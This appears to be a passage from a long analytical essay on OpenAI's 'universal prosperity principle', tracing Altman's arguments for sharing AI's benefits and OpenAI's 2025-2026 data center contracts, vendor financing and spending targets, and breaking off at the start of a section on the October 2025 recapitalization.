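# OpenAI's universal prosperity principle and the case for making AI cheaper through massive investment

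## What AI costs, and how OpenAI argued for sharing its benefits before 2025

OpenAI claims in its universal prosperity principle that everyone can have an excellent life if people get easy-to-use AI backed by a lot of computing power, governments consider new economic models, and huge construction programs and new technology make AI infrastructure much cheaper. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) also uses this belief to explain business decisions that "look weird", such as buying vast amounts of computing power while revenue is small.

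Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published the universal prosperity principle on April 26, 2026, as the third of five principles. Much of it was not new. He and OpenAI had argued for sharing AI's benefits widely since 2015, though they changed their minds more than once about what there was to share and who should share it. Judging the argument requires a few terms about cost, because different kinds of cost are easy to confuse.

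### Four kinds of cost

Compute is the computing power used to build and run AI models. People measure it in chips, arithmetic operations or electric power. Training creates a model, and the developer pays for it before any customer uses the model. Training costs have grown fast. Astral Codex Ten, a blog, gave what it called very rough estimates of $40,000 for training OpenAI's GPT-2, $4 million for GPT-3 and $100 million for GPT-4. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Each request costs money, so the total grows with the number of users.

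Developers measure and bill inference in tokens. A token is a piece of text, about three quarters of an English word on average, so a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. Developers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for the tokens it reads (input).

Infrastructure cost is the cost of having the machines: the chips, the buildings, the cooling, the electricity. Spread over the hours the equipment will work, it comes out as a cost per chip-hour. Serving cost is what the developer then spends to produce a given number of tokens, and simple division connects it to the chip-hour:

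serving cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the chip ÷ millions of tokens the chip produces per hour

Take, for illustration, a chip that costs $3 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the chip turns out 3.6 million tokens, and $3 divided by 3.6 is about $0.83 per million. Halve the hourly cost to $1.50 and the result is about $0.42. Leave the chip at $3 and double its speed, and the result is again about $0.42. (A large model runs on many chips at once. The formula still works, with the cost and the output of the whole group.)

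The speed here is an average that includes idle time. A chip with no work for half the day still costs close to $3 an hour but produces half as many tokens, so each million tokens costs about $1.67. Building data centers faster than customers arrive therefore raises the cost of serving each token, at least for a while, even if the chips were bought cheaply.

The list price is what the developer charges, and it need not match the cost of serving the model. A developer can charge more than that cost to earn back the training bill, or less to win customers. Willison (2024) noted that in May of that year OpenAI charged $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens for GPT-3.5. Willison also pointed out that OpenAI was promising its newest model, GPT-4o, to people on the free version of ChatGPT, the first time it had directly given non-paying users its best model. OpenAI still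 had to cover the cost of producing those users' tokens.

Cost per task is what a user pays to get one piece of work done, which is the token price times the number of tokens used, including retries. Suppose one model charges $10 per million tokens and finishes a job in 30,000 tokens on the first attempt, for $0.30. Another charges $2 per million but uses 60,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds on the third, so the job costs $0.36 even though the token price is a fifth as high. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* uses a broader measure, the "cost of a successful outcome", which also counts the user's time, human oversight and errors. A company that sells expensive models has an obvious interest in counting this way, but the arithmetic is sound. OpenAI also acknowledges that a cheap model that is good enough can widen access a great deal.

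Altman promised in 2026 that infrastructure costs would fall, but people notice the list price or the cost of a task. List prices can fall for years while chips get no cheaper, because engineers get more tokens out of each chip or because the developer accepts a loss. So falling prices alone would not confirm that building more infrastructure made AI cheap.

### A nonprofit that turned out to need billions

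OpenAI's founding announcement of December 11, 2015 mentioned none of this. It described a nonprofit research company that would work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and said AI itself should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the text the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. In that copy, the phrase ends "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely", so it doesn't make safety a condition on how far AI should be shared.

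The founders did not expect money to be a problem. Donors had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Researchers would publish their work, and OpenAI would share any patents with the world.

In its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, OpenAI spoke of distributing "AI's benefits" widely and evenly, whereas its founders had spoken of distributing AI itself. These goals differ because a company can give everyone access to AI and keep the profits, or keep the AI and share the proceeds. Altman has defended versions of both at different times. *An Open Letter*, Not For Private Gain's protest against OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes his 2017 explanation of why OpenAI was a nonprofit: "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders."

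OpenAI wrote its commitment to sharing AI's benefits into its Charter in 2018. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the first commitment, "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over the deployment of AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It said its primary fiduciary duty, the legal term for an obligation to put someone else's interests first, was to humanity. It also expected to need "substantial resources", and promised to keep conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders from compromising the broad benefit.

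The Charter commits OpenAI to distributing benefits broadly without saying how. OpenAI did not specify a price, an amount of compute per person, a fund or a role for governments, and it gave outsiders no way to measure whether benefits were broadly distributed. Almost any later strategy could count as consistent with the Charter, so it is good evidence that OpenAI professed the aim early but does little to support any particular way of reaching it.

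On March 11, 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a new company controlled by the nonprofit's board. It said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, that it had decided to scale up much faster than planned, and that it would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. Donations would not cover that, and ordinary shares would have given investors a claim on everything the company might earn. As a compromise, OpenAI capped returns for first-round investors at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI called this a first step toward ensuring that most of the value it created would benefit everyone.

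TechCrunch noted that an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap only after receiving $1 billion. Even a fiftyfold return would send nothing to the nonprofit under the cap. The cap would share gains only from an unprecedented success, which OpenAI said it expected, with value orders of magnitude beyond what it would owe to investors and employees.

OpenAI expected lower caps in later rounds. In July, when Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its technology, Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft had not been part of the first round and that later investors would have different caps. According to the online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated these caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap was down to "single digits". OpenAI dropped the cap in its recapitalization of October 2025.

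OpenAI said in 2019 that it was buying so much compute to build more capable systems, and that reason matters more to the later argument about motives than the multiple does. Cheap public access was not part of the explanation, and it could hardly have been, since the same announcement said OpenAI was focusing on new technology rather than commercial products. Greg Brockman, one of the founders, told Fortune that the purpose of licensing some technology was to pay for building AGI. Altman has given a similar account. "We didn't realize we were gonna need so much money for compute," he told students in a talk transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024). In May 2024, he said he would start OpenAI as a for-profit company if he could go back to 2015, as Harvard Magazine's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speaks About AI at Harvard* (2024) reported.

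### "Moore's Law for Everything"

Two years after the cap, which would have shared OpenAI's own profits, Altman (2021) proposed sharing the wealth of the whole American economy. His essay of March 16, *Moore's Law for Everything*, started from the worry that as software does more of the work, power moves from labor to capital, and that most people will end up worse off unless public policy adapts.

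Altman reasoned that people can afford a good life either because they have more money or because prices fall, and that AI would lower prices. Labor is the main cost at many steps in the supply of most goods, and AI that does the labor drives that cost toward zero. His example was a house built by robots on land the owner already has, using solar power and materials mined and refined on site. It would cost little more than the rent of the robots, which would also be low if other robots had made them. Under Moore's Law, chips doubled in power for the same price about every two years. Altman asked readers to imagine the prices of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years for decades. After ten years, or five halvings, prices would be about 3% of where they started.

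That example depends heavily on already owning the land. Elsewhere in the essay, Altman called land one of the few truly finite assets and assumed that its value in the United States would roughly double in a decade. Someone without a plot would get a cheap building on expensive ground. He did see part of this problem, noting that televisions and computers had become cheaper while housing, healthcare and higher education had become more expensive. He warned that redistribution alone would fail if those costs kept rising. He proposed a tax on land, which he expected to lower its value relative to other investments and so make it easier to get.

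The tax would go into what he called the American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain valuation would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares, and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in dollars. Each citizen over 18 would get a yearly distribution of dollars and shares to use as they liked. Altman preferred this to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them offshore, and because citizens who hold shares want the same thing as the other shareholders.

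Altman estimated that the payout would be about $13,500 a year per adult, or $1,125 a month. American companies were worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in ten years, to a total of $160 trillion, and that the tax itself would reduce this by 15%, to $136 trillion. A 2.5% tax on that would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, which is close to his figure. He expected the money to buy far more than it did in 2021 because AI would have made most things cheaper. The estimate is somewhat generous because it counts the whole value of American companies, although the proposal would exempt smaller ones. Some of the payout would also be in shares, which could lose value.

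Under his proposal, the full rates would apply only once the economy had grown by 50% from the day the law passed. A constitutional amendment would limit the rates so that voters could not keep raising their own payments, and nobody could sell or borrow against future payments. The tax on companies had to stay well below their average growth rate. Doubling in ten years is growth of about 7.2% a year, so a 2.5% tax would take roughly a third of that growth. He admitted that companies would have reasons to move abroad, stay private, or pay out cash to shareholders instead of investing it, and he sketched answers to the first two problems.

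Altman offered this plan as a conversation starter, so its exact figures were tentative. It is still the most concrete plan for sharing AI's gains that he published in these years. Under it, large AI companies, including OpenAI, would have handed over part of their ownership every year. The plan does not address data centers or the price of compute, and chips appear only as an example of something that got cheaper.

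### Sharing compute instead of money

By the spring of 2024, Altman was talking about compute as the thing to distribute. When a student at Stanford asked about countries that could not build big computers, Altman said that fair access worldwide, for both training and inference, was very important and that offering ChatGPT for free was core to OpenAI's mission. He predicted that people would come to regard a certain amount of compute as a human right. He also said that many countries would want AI infrastructure at home and that he hoped OpenAI could help them build it.

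On a podcast the same month, in a passage quoted by Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, Altman wondered whether the future might hold "Universal Basic Compute" instead of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. He had already backed a trial of cash payments that, according to TechSpot, gave more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. Under the new idea, everybody would get a slice of the computing power behind a future model, such as GPT-7, and could use it, sell it or donate it to cancer research. TechSpot noted that he gave no further detail. A slice that people can sell is a form of income, and its value depends on the price of compute. If compute becomes as cheap as Altman hopes, the slice will still be useful, but selling it will bring in very little money.

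In *GPT-4o*, a short blog post from that May, Altman explained the change of outlook. OpenAI had originally thought it would create AI and use it to benefit the world, but now it looked as though other people would use its AI to make things that benefit everyone. Part of the mission was therefore to put very capable tools in people's hands "for free (or at a great price)", and paid products would help fund the free service. Sharing benefits this way requires no tax or fund, but it depends on low serving costs, because someone else has to cover the cost of each free user.

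In September, Altman (2024) made the infrastructure half of the argument in *The Intelligence Age*. He summarized AI's progress as "deep learning worked" and attributed it to scale, saying that more compute and data had made the systems predictably better. He argued that putting AI in as many hands as possible requires driving down the cost of compute and making it abundant, which takes a lot of energy and chips. He therefore warned that with too little infrastructure, AI would become a scarce resource "that wars get fought over" and "mostly a tool for rich people".

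The warning merges two mechanisms, scarcity and the cost of compute. When more people want AI than the chips can serve, sellers can charge well above serving cost or ration access, and those with the most money get it first. More data centers fix that. But they lower the cost of compute only if building them makes each chip-hour cheaper, through larger production runs, cheaper power or better designs. Tokens could be expensive even with plenty of data centers, if every one had been expensive to build. Altman may well have had both mechanisms in mind, since at Stanford he had listed energy, data centers, chips, chip design and new kinds of networks as parts of a single problem. The essay has no figures for any of these parts.

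Fortune (2024) read Altman's essay as a challenge to the world to build enough data centers and chips to make AI cheaper, and Siegler, a technology columnist, called the lines about infrastructure "the real meat of the meal". Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) noted that OpenAI was reportedly closing an investment round of around $6 billion at a valuation of roughly $150 billion, which gave Altman plenty of incentive to describe how valuable AI would be. Altman told Axios that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was a nice aspiration and not a literal statement.

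A writer for Fast Company Middle East objected that Altman had reduced fair distribution to a matter of producing enough chips and energy, when AI seemed more likely to concentrate intelligence among the few with the resources and skills to apply it. The objection is valid for this essay. Altman promised "shared prosperity" and expected significant changes in the labor market, but he proposed no tax, fund or role for government. Three and a half years earlier, he had written in another essay that most people would lose out without a change in policy. He had not retracted that essay, but he no longer relied on its argument.

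### What was in print by the end of 2024

Set beside these texts, most of the 2026 principle has a clear ancestor.

| Part of the 2026 principle | Closest statement by the end of 2024 | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can have an excellent life | Altman, September 2024: everyone's life can be better than anyone's is now | Same claim, more boldly put |
| Easy-to-use AI with a lot of compute for everyone, who will find new ways to create value | Altman, May 2024: capable tools free or cheap, and other people create the benefits; Slashdot, May 2024: a slice of compute for each person | Same claim, without the stress on ease of use |
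| New science as a main source of better lives | Altman, September 2024: AI will help make scientific progress across the board | Same claim |
| Governments may need to consider new economic models | Altman, March 2021: a fund with two taxes at 2.5% and an estimated payout | Far more specific in 2021 |
| Build huge amounts of infrastructure and develop technology to cut its cost | Altman, September 2024: make compute cheap and abundant; Stanford eCorner, May 2024: chip design and new networks as part of the task | Same claim |

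Altman proposed giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget" in a February 2025 essay, just after the period this section covers. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) reported the proposal. A similar idea, universal basic compute, had appeared nine months earlier.

The sentence about decisions that "look weird" has no proper precedent. Altman had mentioned the practices themselves at Stanford, where he said he wanted to work on the whole chain from energy to chips and help build AI infrastructure in many countries. On spending ahead of revenue, he said he did not care whether OpenAI burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, as long as it could pay its bills and stayed on course to create far more value for society than it spent. He was defending heavy spending by its total benefit to society, and made no claim about how widely people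 would share in that benefit. In *The Intelligence Age* he connected infrastructure with wide access, but as a warning to the world at large, not to explain what OpenAI was buying. He did not say in any of these texts that OpenAI made its own purchases because of a belief in prosperity for everyone.

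## The data center commitments of January 2025 to March 2026

OpenAI began making very large purchases in January 2025. Since then, it has added contracts for chips, cloud capacity and data centers (the buildout) one deal at a time, and some of the suppliers have provided part of the money.

### Stargate

On January 21, 2025, OpenAI and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, announced a new company that would build AI data centers for OpenAI in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the company intended to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank was responsible for its finances and OpenAI for its operations. The other initial shareholders were Oracle, a software and cloud company, and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. In the announcement, OpenAI justified the project by citing American leadership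 in AI, hundreds of thousands of jobs, national security and a "massive economic benefit for the entire world", but did not mention making AI cheaper.

The January announcement also gave no figure for computing power. Companies usually describe a data center's size by the power it can draw, measured in gigawatts (billions of watts). OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025), published in July, described the January commitment as $500 billion for 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt. Together with the first site in Abilene, Texas, the new Oracle agreement brought the capacity under development to more than 5 gigawatts, enough for over 2 million chips.

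By July, OpenAI was using the name Stargate for all its data center partnerships, not just the company announced in January. These included partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power. On September 23, OpenAI (2025) announced five more sites and put Stargate's total at nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion of investment. That total included sites that Oracle would develop and whose computing power OpenAI would buy, so adding Stargate's $500 billion to the supplier contracts counts some of the same capacity twice.

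Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reported that OpenAI had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts by the end of April 2026, a goal it had originally aimed to reach in 2029. Much work remains before the contracted capacity becomes working data centers.

### What OpenAI signed

The largest contract is with Oracle. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Oracle strike $300B cloud computing deal to power AI* (2025) reported on September 10 that OpenAI had confirmed a signed agreement to buy $300 billion of computing infrastructure over roughly five years. The deal involves 4.5 gigawatts of power, more than the output of two Hoover Dams. Bowden's *OpenAI Signs $300B Cloud Deal With Oracle to Expand Stargate Data Centers* (2025) reports that the contract starts in 2027.

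Twelve days later, OpenAI (2025) announced a much looser deal with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. The two companies had signed a letter of intent, which sets out planned terms but usually isn't binding. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the systems were deployed. The companies hoped to settle the details in the following weeks.

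OpenAI (2025) had a "definitive agreement", the usual term for a binding contract, with Nvidia's rival AMD for 6 gigawatts of chips. The announcement doesn't include a total price, but AMD's finance chief expected tens of billions of dollars in revenue. A week later, on October 13, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would design its own chips and have Broadcom, another chip company, develop and deploy 10 gigawatts of them. The companies had signed only a term sheet, an outline of a future contract, for the racks that would hold these chips.

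In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services as part of its recapitalization. In November, it committed to spending $38 billion with Amazon Web Services (OpenAI, 2025). Amazon announced a $100 billion expansion of that deal in February 2026, including about 2 gigawatts of its Trainium chips. The research firm Bernstein estimates that OpenAI's contracts with CoreWeave have a ceiling of $22.4 billion but no guaranteed minimum (reported in 杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*).

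| Supplier | Date | Size | Duration | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | July 2025 (capacity), September 2025 (price) | 4.5 gigawatts, $300 billion | About five years from 2027 | Firm purchase |
| Nvidia | September 22, 2025 | At least 10 gigawatts; Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion | From late 2026, no end date | Letter of intent |
| AMD | October 6, 2025 | 6 gigawatts, no total price | From late 2026, over several generations of chips | Binding agreement, plus an option on AMD shares |
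| Broadcom | October 13, 2025 | 10 gigawatts, no price | Late 2026 to the end of 2029 | Term sheet for the racks |
| Amazon | November 3, 2025 | $38 billion | Seven years | Firm purchase |
| CoreWeave | 2025 | Up to $22.4 billion | Not public | Ceiling without a guaranteed minimum |
| Amazon | February 27, 2026 | Another $100 billion, including about 2 gigawatts | Eight years | Firm purchase |

The gigawatts in the table can't be added together either, because the chip and data center deals may overlap. Oracle's site in Abilene, for instance, runs on Nvidia systems, so the same gigawatt could appear in both the Nvidia letter and the Oracle contract.

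### Suppliers who pay their customer

In vendor financing, a supplier lends money to a customer or buys shares in it, and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. The practice is old and often sensible, because a supplier that wants the order and knows the business may accept a risk that a bank would refuse.

Under the Nvidia letter, OpenAI would deploy a gigawatt of Nvidia systems, Nvidia would buy shares in OpenAI, and OpenAI could put the cash toward more systems. Nvidia's $100 billion, spread evenly over ten gigawatts, comes to $10 billion per gigawatt. That is a fifth of the cost at Stargate's $50 billion per gigawatt, so OpenAI would have had to find the other four fifths elsewhere.

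Instead of cash, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a fixed price. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI signs AMD deal for 6GW of AI GPUs* put the price at one cent a share and the possible stake at about 10% of AMD. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it buys more chips, if AMD's share price also reaches set targets, the highest of which is $600. If every condition were met, OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for shares worth $96 billion at $600 each, and could sell them to pay for the chips. In effect the warrant is a discount, which lowers the price OpenAI pays for chips but not the cost of producing them. AMD's other shareholders bear the cost of the discount because each of their shares then represents a smaller part of the company.

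US Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) made the critics' case in a January 28 letter to Altman, describing "circular spending arrangements" and a web of debt among OpenAI's partners that might endanger the wider economy. The arrangements are circular because a supplier that invests in OpenAI can get its money back as revenue when OpenAI buys its products. The supplier's sales then look like evidence of demand for AI, even though the supplier paid for part of that demand. If OpenAI ran into trouble, the supplier would lose a customer and the value of its OpenAI shares at the same time.

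Warren overstated the Nvidia deal when she wrote that OpenAI had agreed to purchase 10 gigawatts, because the deal was only a letter of intent. Her point about debt does not depend on that deal. She cited reports that partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centers for OpenAI, which kept most of the debt off OpenAI's books. Companies like Oracle and CoreWeave rely on OpenAI's payments to service their debt. Those payments ultimately depend on money from outside these deals, from people and businesses that pay to use AI.

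### The reasons Altman gave in 2025

Altman defended growing investment in three essays during 2025, on somewhat different grounds each time.

In *Three Observations*, from February 2025, Altman claimed that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. This means each equal step up in intelligence multiplies the resources needed, so if one step takes ten times today's resources, two steps take a hundred times. He also claimed that the value to society of each further step grows very fast, and therefore saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

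His remaining observation was that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that people use much more AI as it gets cheaper. The cost here is what people pay for the same quality of answer, whichever model provides it. His example was the price per token, which he said dropped about 150-fold from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024. His rule implies a drop of only roughly 20- to 30-fold over such a period, so the example is a poor guide to the general rate.

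Cheaper AI increases the need for data centers, because people use it more and that takes more chips. The universal prosperity principle reverses the order, with AI getting cheaper because OpenAI builds infrastructure. Both effects can occur together. But the price drop that Altman cited happened in 2023 and 2024, before Stargate existed, so it can't be evidence that Stargate would make AI cheap.

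The essay connects low prices with sharing AI's benefits. Altman worried that the balance of power between capital and labor "could easily get messed up", and wrote that technology did not seem to increase equality automatically. He was open to giving everyone a compute budget, but also thought that "relentlessly driving the cost of intelligence as low as possible" might have the same effect.

In June, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman went further and predicted that the cost of intelligence would eventually fall close to the cost of electricity. If robots mine the minerals, run the factories and build both the data centers and more robots, chips and buildings would become much cheaper, leaving electricity as the main cost. Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million queries would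 cost $34.

That prediction depends on automating the production of data centers, and in 2025 people were still doing the work. When OpenAI announced the Oracle agreement in July, it said that electricians, equipment operators and technicians from more than 20 states were working in Abilene. Robots may eventually build data centers, but the prediction is of little use in judging how the sites ordered in 2025 would affect costs. Altman nonetheless wrote that intelligence too cheap to meter was "well within grasp", nine months after calling it a nice aspiration. He also argued that once researchers had made sure AI systems would act as people collectively want, the next aim should be to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated. This is the closest statement in the three essays to the 2026 principle.

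*Abundant Intelligence*, from September, returned to the scarcity of compute. Altman wrote that with 10 gigawatts, AI could "maybe" figure out how to cure cancer, or how to provide customized tutoring to every student on earth, but that anyone short of compute would have to choose between them. He gave no estimate to support either possibility. The general point is sound enough, since a chip being used for research can't be used for tutoring at the same time. More chips would ease that choice, though some uses would always have to be given up.

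Altman also set a goal of a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, or 52 gigawatts a year. At Stargate's $50 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $2.6 trillion a year, about five times the entire Stargate commitment, so the goal makes little sense unless construction gets far cheaper. He acknowledged that reaching it would take years and need innovation at every level, from chips and power to building and robotics.

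The same essay includes a commercial reason for the spending, that more compute is "the literal key to increasing revenue". Wide access was another reason. In the September announcement of five new sites, Altman called compute "the key to ensuring everyone can benefit from AI", and the three partners expected better cost efficiency at the two SoftBank sites to make high-performance compute more widely accessible. OpenAI was therefore linking its data centers to cheaper and wider access seven months before the universal prosperity principle, though eight months after it announced Stargate on other grounds.

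### $1.4 trillion against $13 billion

On November 6, 2025, Altman wrote in a post on X, quoted in CIOL (2025), that OpenAI's commitments totaled roughly $1.4 trillion over the next eight years. He expected the company to finish 2025 with an annualized revenue run rate above $20 billion. A run rate projects the revenue of a recent short period, such as a month, over a full year, so at a fast-growing company it exceeds what the company earned in the past twelve months. OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025 was $13.1 billion, according to Deep News' *AI Giant Slashes Infrastructure Spending Target by Over 50%*.

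The commitments were about 107 times that year's revenue. Spread evenly over eight years, they come to $175 billion a year, or about 13 times the revenue. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because most of the bills would come later and revenue was growing fast. Altman expected revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, from business customers, consumer devices, robotics, scientific work and the sale of computing power to others. But OpenAI was also losing money, and Warren cited a net loss of $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025.

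Warren calculated that OpenAI would fall as much as $300 billion short of its $1.4 trillion in commitments. She took the company's internal projections of $100 billion in revenue in 2028 and $200 billion in 2030, assumed $200 billion a year from 2029 through 2033, and got a total of $1.1 trillion. Her estimate overstates the gap by leaving out the $90 billion that OpenAI expected for 2026 and 2027 and allowing no growth after 2030, but understates it by assuming that OpenAI could spend all its revenue on compute.

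By the time of Altman's post, OpenAI's contracts with public prices added up to about $610 billion, or 44% of the $1.4 trillion: $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $38 billion with Amazon and a maximum of $22.4 billion with CoreWeave. The rest must come from deals without a published price and from plans that OpenAI had not announced. Among those deals, the AMD agreement was binding, but Nvidia had signed only a letter of intent and Broadcom a term sheet, so the word "commitments" overstated how firm some of the total was.

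### The dispute over a government backstop

Altman wrote the post because of a remark by Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer. In a Wall Street Journal interview on November 5, Friar described how hard it is to finance chips and said OpenAI was looking for help from banks, private equity and perhaps governments. According to a transcript in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm in suggesting federal government “backstop”* (2025), she called for "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". Warren later quoted Friar as answering "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment.

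Under such a guarantee, the government repays the lender if the borrower can't. Lenders then charge less interest and, as Friar pointed out, lend a larger share of what the equipment is worth. Suppose a company wants $10 billion of chips and lenders will normally advance $6 billion. With a guarantee they might advance $9 billion, and the company would need only $1 billion of its own money instead of $4 billion. This would lower the cost of infrastructure, a goal of the universal prosperity principle, by moving the risk to taxpayers.

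Friar withdrew the remark the same evening, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", as Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reported. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI, according to Tom's Hardware (2025).

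Within hours, Altman posted that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He wrote that if OpenAI failed and could not fix the problem, other companies would continue serving customers. He thought governments might instead build and own computing capacity, provided that the gains went to the public. He confirmed that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories, but distinguished these from guarantees for privately owned data centers.

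He also said OpenAI was committing itself so early because large projects take years, demand was already greater than supply, and OpenAI was limiting use and holding back features for lack of capacity. He thought having too little computing power was a bigger and more likely risk to OpenAI than having too much. The shortage was a real reason to expand, but no one could tell from it how much capacity people would want in 2030. In a surplus, OpenAI and the lenders to its partners would lose money on idle chips, while users might well get cheaper AI as owners cut prices to keep their machines in use.

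Critics soon found a letter that OpenAI had sent to the White House on October 27, nine days before Friar's interview. In it, OpenAI asked for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" to expand American industrial capacity, and for tax credits for AI servers and data centers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025). Altman replied that the proposals were for the whole industry, not just for OpenAI. The Decoder objected that industry-wide guarantees would still shift risk to the public and that OpenAI would likely gain the most.

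Altman's denial was narrower than it sounded. By Warren's account, OpenAI wanted the loans and guarantees for American manufacturing, including parts for the power grid, so the letter does not directly contradict what Altman wrote about data centers, although Friar's original answer does. OpenAI also wanted Congress to extend the tax credit for chip factories, worth 35% of qualifying investment, to data centers, which would give them public money without a formal guarantee.

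Warren was not satisfied. In a November 18 letter to Sacks, posted by the Senate Banking Committee, she had already raised the possibility that OpenAI was pursuing "a deliberate strategy to entangle itself with the federal government", which would leave officials little choice but to bail it out in a crisis. No bailout had happened, and such a strategy is hard to prove. But the large debts of OpenAI's partners would give a government some reason to step in, whatever OpenAI intended.

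### February 2026: the $600 billion target and the $110 billion round

Three months after Altman's post, OpenAI gave investors a much smaller spending target of about $600 billion on compute by 2030, and projected more than $280 billion in revenue for that year. Gizchina's *OpenAI Scales Back to $600 Billion Compute Plan Amid Investor Concerns* (2026) reported that some investors had worried the buildout was growing faster than revenue, and called the new figure a more defined target. Futurism saw it as a sign that Altman had realized OpenAI might be overcommitted. There was some evidence that growth was weaker than OpenAI had planned. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives*, wrote that ChatGPT had reportedly missed an internal target of 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It had more than 900 million the following February.

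A week after the reset, on February 27, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) nevertheless announced $110 billion in new investment: $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank. The investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, or $840 billion with it, so their $110 billion would buy about 13% of the company. Amazon would pay only $15 billion at first. The other $35 billion depended on conditions, which Tom's Hardware noted the companies had not named.

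Amazon and Nvidia, which both sell OpenAI computing power or chips, invested $80 billion of the $110 billion. Amazon invested on the same day that OpenAI promised to spend another $100 billion with it, so this contract, the largest new one of early 2026, was at least as circular as those critics had attacked in the autumn. Amazon said the expanded agreement lowered the cost of producing intelligence at scale, but gave no figures.

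Most of the reset's apparent $800 billion cut comes from counting over a shorter period. The $1.4 trillion covered eight years, to about 2033, while the $600 billion runs only to 2030. Spread evenly at $175 billion a year, the old plan would have cost $875 billion over five years. But the spending was not spread evenly, because the Oracle contract starts only in 2027 and suppliers deliver capacity in stages. Bernstein estimated, as 杨 reported in November 2026, that OpenAI's disclosed agreements would cost $614 billion by 2030 if everything went to plan, with the yearly bill peaking at $184 billion in 2031. OpenAI could thus meet a target of about $600 billion while keeping nearly all of its contracts. The estimate includes the Amazon expansion, which OpenAI signed after the reset, so it isn't an exact guide to what the company had counted in February.

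The clearest change was to Nvidia's deal. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reported that the proposed investment of up to $100 billion became the $30 billion stake. The letter of intent had covered 10 gigawatts, but OpenAI's February announcement listed 5 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity, 3 for inference and 2 for training. OpenAI had never been bound to the larger amount. It may also have dropped or postponed other uncontracted plans within the $1.4 trillion without outsiders being able to tell.

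OpenAI's big signed contracts were still in place in November 2026. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted the contracts with Oracle (roughly $300 billion) and Microsoft ($250 billion) in full. Its total for signed OpenAI contracts was $730.4 billion, including maximum amounts that OpenAI may never spend. By then OpenAI had also dropped the $600 billion target. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported a projection of about $856 billion for compute and infrastructure by 2030. Most of the contracts have no published cancellation terms, so it isn't possible to say how much OpenAI would still owe if it cancelled them.

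## The recapitalization of October 2025

OpenAI could not pay for its data centers out of revenue, so it needed investors who would put in tens of billions of dollars at a time. Until October 2025, it could promise them only a limited return. On October 28 it gave them ordinary shares instead, a change of ownership that it calls its recapitalization.

### From capped profits to ordinary shares

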